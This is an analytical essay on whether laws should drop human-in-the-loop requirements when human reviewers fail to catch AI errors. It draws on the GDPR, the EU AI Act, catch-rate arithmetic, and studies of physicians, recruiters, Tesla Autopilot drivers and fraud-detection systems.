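# Should the law drop human-in-the-loop requirements when reviewers cannot catch AI errors?

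## What do human-oversight laws require, and what does it mean for a reviewer to fail?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that lets an organisation use an AI system in a serious decision only if a person takes part and can approve, change or stop the decision. The person's job is to catch the system's mistakes. Lawmakers and courts have imposed this requirement on software that scores welfare claimants, advises judges or identifies faces for the police.

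In face recognition, for example, software compares faces filmed on a street with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to act on any match it reports. Officers in London judged the matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, according to a study cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). This means that at most a third of the matches were correct. In Detroit, police arrested a man based solely on a match that was clearly wrong. Officers in both cities did not have to follow the software.

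In cases like these, where testing shows that the reviewer cannot catch the system's errors, the proposal would have the law stop relying on the reviewer and do one of three things instead. It could ban that use of the system. It could require approval before use, so that nobody may run the system until a public body has accepted evidence that it is safe and suitable. Or it could make the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, strictly liable, so that the provider pays for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless.

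Few authors defend that whole package. Green, whose article supplies much of the empirical case against reviewers, wants policymakers to stop treating human oversight as a remedy for bad algorithms. But he rejects both simply abandoning oversight and generally banning government algorithms. He would require an agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and the proposed form of oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and then wait for public review and approval.

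### Three ways to write the requirement

The best-known rule is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right to refuse decisions "based solely on automated processing", a term that also covers profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Read literally, the word "solely" means that the article does not apply if an employee is involved in the decision.

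European regulators saw the loophole early, and their joint guidance on the GDPR requires oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the judgment to mean that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender's final answer rests decisively on it, even where a member of the lender's staff has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, having a reviewer who always follows the score makes little legal difference.

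A European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected to it. Member states then appeared to drop the change, which was absent from a draft of their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

Green wanted to know how far such rules had spread, so he searched for laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on some disputed American risk-scoring tools. He found 41 documents with instructions for public bodies on how people should oversee algorithms, and sorted them by central principle.

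- Twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" on its own. Argentina, Kenya and South Africa follow the GDPR's pattern closely. Green's complaint is that most high-stakes public algorithms already leave the last word to an official, so the restriction never touches them, and that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of the rule.
- Fourteen stress that the official keeps discretion. Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing because they remained free to depart from it.
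- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None of these defines the word, though Green finds three recurring ingredients: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs the other evidence instead of leaning on the output.

The counts cover only the documents Green's search found, which are not a representative sample of the world's laws. Ten of the fourteen "discretion" documents concern the American risk-scoring tools, so that group mainly shows how vendors, agencies and courts defended those tools against public criticism. The survey is more useful for showing what lawmakers believed a reviewer could do. All three approaches rely on the reviewer being able to tell a good output from a bad one.

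### What the AI Act asks, and of whom

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to specify what a human reviewer needs. Its oversight duties cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is safety components of products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). The second is systems meant for certain uses in eight listed areas, including employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts (Annex III).

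Article 14 obliges the provider to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it. Under the text as consolidated in July 2026, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking. The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

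The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions or services, also has oversight duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

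Face recognition gets extra rules. Before a deployer acts on an identification from a remote biometric system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effect "based solely" on the system's output. The word "solely" has already caused problems in the GDPR.

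Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the causes of automation bias and the duties the Act assigns. Psychologists trace the bias partly to the interface and the instructions, which the provider controls, and partly to workload, fatigue and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will do no more than tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, the measures have to work, and deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. While the Act was in preparation, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. The final recitals do not repeat the Parliament's warning about automation bias.

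No court can have settled the point, because neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If those systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that buys a scoring system in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies to it.

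The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", and a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one by requiring a person to take part. The amount of human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as filing documents before anyone assesses them.

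In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) attributes a narrower rule to the draft, under which a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. The draft's passage on human involvement has no such condition, so the system stays high-risk whether or not the person can overturn its output. This stops providers from adding a token reviewer to escape the Act, but it does not settle what follows when a high-risk system has such a reviewer. If the reviewer lacks the power to override, the answer seems to be in Article 14, which lists that power. A reviewer who has the power but cannot tell when to use it is a harder problem, and neither Article 14 nor the draft gives a test for it.

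One exemption from the high-risk class does depend on human review. It can cover a system that compares finished human decisions with past patterns, if the system will not replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can affect this review too, and that the provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies.

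### Measuring a reviewer

"Reviewer" here means whoever the law or the deployer relies on to catch a system's errors. That includes a driver using Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. A caseworker may have an hour to review a finished recommendation, while a driver has to monitor steering and braking continuously, and a two-second delay can make a correction useless.

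Two rates describe how well any of these people do. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and the wrongful override rate is *w*, then the share of wrong decisions after review is

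*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces the number of errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For example, suppose the same hypothetical reviewer checks two different systems, and in each case corrects 40% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of right ones to wrong.

| Out of 1,000 cases | System wrong 30% of the time | System wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 100 |
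| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 120 | 40 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 215 | 105 |

The same person prevents 85 errors in one job and adds five in the other. As systems improve, it gets harder for a reviewer to prevent more errors than they add. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 99 times their wrongful override rate. The catch rate may also fall as systems improve. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that reviewers lose the ability to override a system when it is good, but his paper is a formal model of liability and does not measure this decline.

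Counting errors also treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are. A driver who brakes unnecessarily does less damage than one who fails to brake. The relevant measure for the law is harm, so a demonstrated failure is a test result showing that review, under working conditions, does not reduce harm by as much as the law assumes. A trial in which rested experts examine ten cases in a quiet room does not reproduce working conditions. Article 14 refers to preventing or minimising risks but sets no figure for the reduction, so someone would have to choose one. A lenient regulator might ask only that review do more good than harm, while a stricter one would ask whether the remaining errors are few enough to justify using the system at all.

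*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that the deployer appointed and trained a reviewer, but not learn from this how often the reviewer catches errors. One bad decision doesn't establish that either, since Laux and Ruschemeier note that it takes many data points to establish a bias. They consider re-running a review process as an experiment too slow and costly for most lawsuits, and expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for instance by checking time stamps for signs that staff were not paying attention. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so some of this evidence should survive.

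Both rates can be measured only if someone can establish the right answer. This is usually possible for a face match, and the answer is obvious in a collision. It is harder to establish in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats its system as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the output is unfair by the provider's measure. But a reviewer may reasonably see nothing wrong in a difference of one candidate, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier also hold that there is no independent standard of correctness for court judgments. Demonstrated failure is therefore a workable trigger in some fields but barely usable in others, including some of the fields with the highest stakes.

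### A poor system and a strong one

Even a clear finding that a reviewer has failed leaves two very different situations open.

In the poor-system case, the system makes many errors and the reviewer cannot correct enough of them. London's face matching appears to be an example. Removing the officer would not improve the matches, and any errors the officer did catch would go through. In the table, dropping the reviewer raises wrong decisions from 215 to 300. In this case, the use of the system itself needs to be defended.

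In the strong-system case, the system is better than the reviewer, who adds nothing or makes the results worse. In the table's right-hand column, dropping the reviewer lowers the errors from 105 to 100. Pretrial detention in the United States may be a real example, though a disputable one. Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately than public servants, and reports that judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Whether each of those detentions was a mistake depends on how one weighs liberty against the risk of a new offence, and a prediction cannot settle that.

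The invented reviewer had the same catch rate with both systems, so a catch rate alone does not distinguish them. A test has to compare the system alone, the system with its reviewer, and the person working without the system. Suppose an unaided official would get 150 of the 1,000 cases wrong. The poor system makes 215 errors even with its reviewer, so the agency would do better to switch it off. The strong system makes fewer errors than the official with or without review.

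One product can also belong to both cases. A system may be accurate for most applicants but poor for a minority about whom it had little data. A reviewer who is useless on average may then be the only protection those people have. Testers will miss this unless they break down the error rate by group.

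## How good is the evidence that reviewers miss errors?

Green wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight laws require. Newer experiments mostly support this, but they measure different things, and few report the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. Many of these experiments are in medicine, where test cases usually have known right answers. Researchers give doctors cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and record their conclusions.

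### Doctors given wrong advice

Under the AI Act, overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 comes close to testing whether awareness is enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in judging its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. A randomly chosen half got the suggestions unaltered, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

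Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each was in. The group with clean advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

Those averages probably understate the harm done by a wrong suggestion that a doctor read. Only half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Because every physician had taken the course and had access to the AI, the trial cannot show whether the course helped or whether the doctors would have done better without the AI.

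In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did record what doctors thought before they saw the advice. They built CORA, which answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without.

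The catch rate was still low. The paper reports other measures, but its counts are detailed enough to calculate both rates defined earlier.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right after seeing CORA | 577 | 31 |

Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right, a wrongful override rate of about 10%, and in most of those they had stuck to their own wrong answer. CORA would have made 92 errors without review, but the total with physicians reviewing it was 128. This is the strong-system case again with real people, although they were answering exam questions rather than treating patients.

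The citations made a large difference to whether physicians abandoned a correct answer when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had been right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of CORA's sources supported CORA's answer, and in 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Earlier studies found the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got most of these cases wrong.

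An often-quoted figure from 2023 comes from a study in which forty clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with it, according to Bauer. (The match with the mammogram figure is a coincidence.) Because this is a share of the clinicians' errors, a group that made very few mistakes could produce the same percentage. It doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the clinicians caught.

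A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of such experiments on human-AI combinations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of the evidence that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and adds that they can also introduce their own errors and biases.

### Recruiters and bankers given biased advice

Doctors in these trials often trusted the AI too much. In a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people hardly trusted the AI at all but still let its bias affect their choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for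 a job or a loan.

The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers therefore knew how each had performed, and they paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group of professionals chose without recommendations. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grade each applicant got for gender and nationality.

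The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. When either model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic model changed which applicants they chose. Professionals working alone had favoured women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians.

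Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI Act names only automation bias, but an overseer who has learned to be sceptical of the system may override it in the wrong places. Some of these professionals overrode the fair model to pick the kind of candidate they already preferred, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the work for the Commission, says human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

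The experiment does not give a catch rate, because no single choice between two applicants was a known error. The bias appears only in the totals, so a reviewer who sees one pair at a time would struggle to notice it. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override and complained that they got no feedback on how decisions turned out. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which more training would not change.

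### Drivers using Autopilot

The best-documented failure outside a test setting involves Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive enough to supervise it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators set aside 377 of them because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had played no part. In 211 of the rest, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

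For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention.

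NHTSA puts much of the blame on the design. Compared with other makers' systems, Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and could be used in a wide range of conditions. If a driver tried to correct the steering by hand, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off, whereas other makers' systems paused and resumed by themselves. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers from correcting the system, which is their job as supervisors.

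Even NHTSA's investigation did not measure how often drivers catch the system's errors, because it began with crashes and so left out drivers who braked in time. The crash rate is also uncertain, because Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. The investigation does establish that many drivers missed hazards they had ample time to see, and that the safeguard meant to keep them watching did not work.

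In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on American roads, and sent them a software update with stronger controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. When NHTSA tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

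NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, nearly 99%, by January 2026. This figure counts only cars with the new software and does not measure whether their drivers watch the road. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of the follow-up inquiry, which may still be open.

The problem persists. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NHTSA also has two separate investigations, one into poor visibility and one into traffic violations, involving Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires an attentive driver.

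### Where reviewers did catch the errors

The best evidence that reviewers do catch errors comes from child-welfare staff. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports about children deserved a closer look. The software had been miscalculating some of its inputs on families' past contact with child welfare, so some of the scores were wrong. Gupta (2020), summarizing the study in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that the workers' decisions matched the correct score better than the wrong one on their screens. In particular, they took up cases that the displayed score had rated too low.

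This was real work, and nobody had planted the errors, so it was more realistic than any of the medical experiments. But errors were easier for these workers to catch, because they could look up the correct history in the agency's own records and had long practice in screening calls without a score. A doctor given a plausible but wrong diagnosis cannot look up the right one in a file.

Some medical results are also encouraging. In a randomised trial of a language model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented statements, in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually identified the hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. But many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The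 cardiologists also counted the hallucinations themselves, so the 6.5% would leave out any they missed.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement from tissue samples was above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not comparable with the dermatologists' record, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. The experts switched from wrong to right 29 times, so on this measure following the AI did slightly more harm than good.

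In the successful cases, the reviewer could check the output against evidence that did not come from the system. The child-welfare workers had the family's file. The dermatologists resisted CORA's wrong answers almost every time they found its sources unconvincing. This suggests that an interface that shows reviewers the underlying evidence can help them catch more errors, although Chanda and colleagues did not compare CORA with a version that showed no sources. Dermatologists who already doubted an answer may simply have judged its sources more harshly.

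Independent evidence is not enough for reviewers to catch errors. Tesla drivers could see the whole road, but they lacked a reason to keep watching it during the long stretches when nothing went wrong.

### Why training and explanations often do not help

Most training on automation bias teaches people that AI systems make mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan already knew that. They needed to know which three of the six suggestions were wrong, which a general warning does not show. If they had become suspicious of every suggestion, they would have rejected good advice along with the bad and raised their wrongful override rate.

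Explanations concern the particular case, which makes them look more promising, but they usually come from the same system that made the error. They can therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive without adding independent evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

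Practice does not reliably teach reviewers to catch errors either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked and had used it for several rounds.

Reviewing also gets harder once the system is better than the reviewer. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 171 of them (78%). A physician who knew only this would do best to defer to CORA every time, and would then never catch an error. To be useful as a reviewer, the physician has to distinguish the 48 decisions in which CORA was wrong from the 171 in which it only seemed wrong.

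As the system improves, it makes fewer errors, and those that remain are likely to be ones that the reviewer finds convincing. People also defer more when an output is difficult to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is consistent with the recent trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

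Reviewers' skills can also fade. Gupta contrasts the child-welfare workers with the pilots of an Air France flight whose autopilot disengaged. In his account, the pilots decided badly because they had never trained without the automation. The workers who caught the bad scores had learned the job before the scoring system was installed. An agency that hires caseworkers after installing such a system may face the same problem as the pilots in ten years.

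### What should count as proof

A 2023 policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW recommends against relying on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. This is close to the rule under discussion. How good would such a test have to be before its result had legal consequences?

A better test would have to reproduce the reviewer's working conditions. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the recruiters and bankers made only 12 choices each. Neither experiment shows how a caseworker reviews the hundredth file of the week. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often harmful switches occurred, but it made the resulting estimates worse, so counting the switches alone would miss some of the harm.

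The test also needs enough errors, because with too few, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an inspector watches a reviewer handle 20 wrong outputs, and the reviewer catches six. The catch rate is 30%, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 15% to 52%. If the law required a catch rate of at least 50%, a regulator who had to prove failure would lose, because the true rate could be as high as 52%. If the deployer had to prove success instead, it would lose even if the minimum were only 20%.

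With 60 errors caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%, which would show that reviewers fall short of a 50% standard. But a system that errs once in a hundred cases needs about 20,000 cases to produce 200 errors, so testers may prefer to plant known errors among real cases. The interval also understates the uncertainty if the results are not independent, as when three people review all the cases or the same mistake keeps recurring.

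Published research often falls short of this standard. In the CORA study's most striking result, physicians held on to a correct answer in 8 of 23 decisions, and the interval for that rate runs from 17% to 53%. This is enough to justify concern and further testing, but it would be weak grounds for banning a product.

A test of human review needs to compare the system alone, the person alone and the two together. The CORA study allows that comparison, but the trial in Pakistan and NHTSA's collection of crashes do not. NHTSA could still act on the crashes because the hazards were visible, the harm was severe and the cause lay partly in a design that Tesla could change. A regulator can reasonably order a repair on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

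Testing on this scale costs money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that such studies need specialists in human behaviour, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. It suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if doubt remains. That would save money, but the physicians in Pakistan would have passed a checklist that asked about training. A safer version would always require an experiment for the uses that can do the most harm.

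Finally, reviewers may fail a test because of a bad interface or an impossible workload. Some do catch errors when they have the necessary records and experience, so the deployer and the provider should normally get a chance to redesign the review before the law drops the requirement. The redesign should have a deadline and be followed by a second test with a published result, which the Autopilot recall apparently still lacks.

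## Is a weak reviewer better than none?

The main argument for keeping a weak reviewer is that even one who catches only 30% of a system's errors stops errors that would otherwise go through. This holds if the reviewer leaves correct outputs alone, and if the system would still be used, and be just as accurate, with nobody checking it, but either condition can fail.

### How much a reviewer has to catch

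Review reduces the number of errors, as shown earlier, only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Solving for *e* gives a break-even point. If all errors count equally, the reviewer is worth having only when the system is wrong in more than

*w* / (*c* + *w*)

of cases. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones. The break-even point is about 9%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, review raises the error rate to 6.35%, because in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 15 of the 50 wrong outputs and spoils 28 or 29 of the 950 right ones. A better reviewer, who catches 60% and also spoils 3%, breaks even at just under 5%.

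| Share of decisions that are wrong | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 5% | 20% |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 6.35% | 16.4% |
| Reviewer who catches 60% | 4.85% | 10.4% |

The objection therefore holds for the worse system, where even the weak reviewer prevents 36 errors per 1,000 cases, but not for the better system, where the same reviewer adds 13 or 14.

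The dermatologists who reviewed CORA's answers had a catch rate of 34% and a wrongful override rate of about 10%, which puts their break-even point near 24%. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. If both rates stayed the same, the dermatologists would have reduced errors only when reviewing a system that was wrong about twice as often.

The result can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. If the errors a reviewer catches are on average *k* times as harmful as the errors the reviewer adds, review reduces harm when *kec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For the weak reviewer and the 5% system, *k* has to be above 1.9. For example, a benefits agency's reviewer might cancel some false fraud accusations but also some true ones. A legislator who thinks a false accusation is at least twice as bad as a missed fraud could reasonably keep that reviewer, even though total mistakes increase.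 For the better reviewer and the 20% system, review would do net harm only if the added errors were more than five times as harmful as the caught ones.

The weighting can also count against the reviewer, as it may when American judges override recommendations to release defendants. Green also cites research in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An average wrongful override rate would hide this disparity. A law could limit the damage by letting reviewers change outputs in only one direction, for instance to cancel an accusation but never add one.

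The best real example of a weak check beating no check comes from Michigan. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that the state's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. With no employee involved, MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where an employee had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

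The gap probably overstates how much the reviewers helped. If the two groups of cases had been alike, staff would have had to throw out at least 94% of the false accusations to cut the false share from 93% to 44%. That is nearly three times the share of errors the dermatologists caught. More likely, staff handled different cases. But with a system this bad, hardly any reviewer could have made the accusations less accurate. Even cancelling accusations at random would have removed about 13 false ones for every true one.

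Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false. For systems like this, Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only on condition that people often override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

### Does the promise of review get bad systems adopted?

Comparing a system with and without its reviewer makes sense only if the agency would use the system either way. Green argues that the promise of human oversight gives policymakers and the public a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt tools they should reject. If he is right, the system with its reviewer should be compared with the old way of deciding. In the first section's hypothetical example, a reviewer cut a poor system's errors from 300 to 215 in 1,000 cases, but an official without the system would have made 150. If the agency bought the system only because it came with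 a reviewer, the oversight rule caused 65 extra errors.

His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 sentencing case involving a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The state's supreme court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required a list of warnings to accompany each score. It also had concerns about due process, so it said that scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

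Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing has to change some of them. He thinks the court should have examined the quality of COMPAS and asked whether an algorithm ought to affect a sentence at all, and that the warnings were a weak substitute. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, which found that warnings of the kind the court ordered had limited effects.

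The Austrian Public Employment Service made a similar defence of an algorithm that informs decisions about what help job seekers get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a human had to review. Green objects that the agency took credit for the algorithm's precision and used the caseworker to deflect criticism of the algorithm's mistakes.

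Such reassurances are sometimes true. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child-welfare risk score by pointing to its call workers' willingness to use their own discretion. The workers did override many of the miscalculated scores, so the county was at least partly right, though it had no test result to show this when it made the claim.

Officials and judges in these cases cited human discretion as a reason to accept a tool, but we don't know whether any of them would have rejected it otherwise. Wisconsin's courts were already using COMPAS, and the state supreme court might have allowed it on other grounds. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how often agencies buy such systems, and how closely they examine them first, in places with and without an oversight rule. Green's survey of 41 documents covers what the rules require and has no data on purchases. His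 argument is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify the harm.

Green also argues that a reviewer who caught every error would make police face recognition look even more acceptable, which would make it harder to oppose for people who object to it as mass surveillance. That may be a good reason to prohibit a use of AI, but it applies equally to good and bad reviewers, so it doesn't help decide what to do when a reviewer fails a test.

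### Who gets the blame

A weak reviewer may also protect the company or agency from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for cases in which a person is held responsible despite having had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

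Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were relying on misleading instruments.

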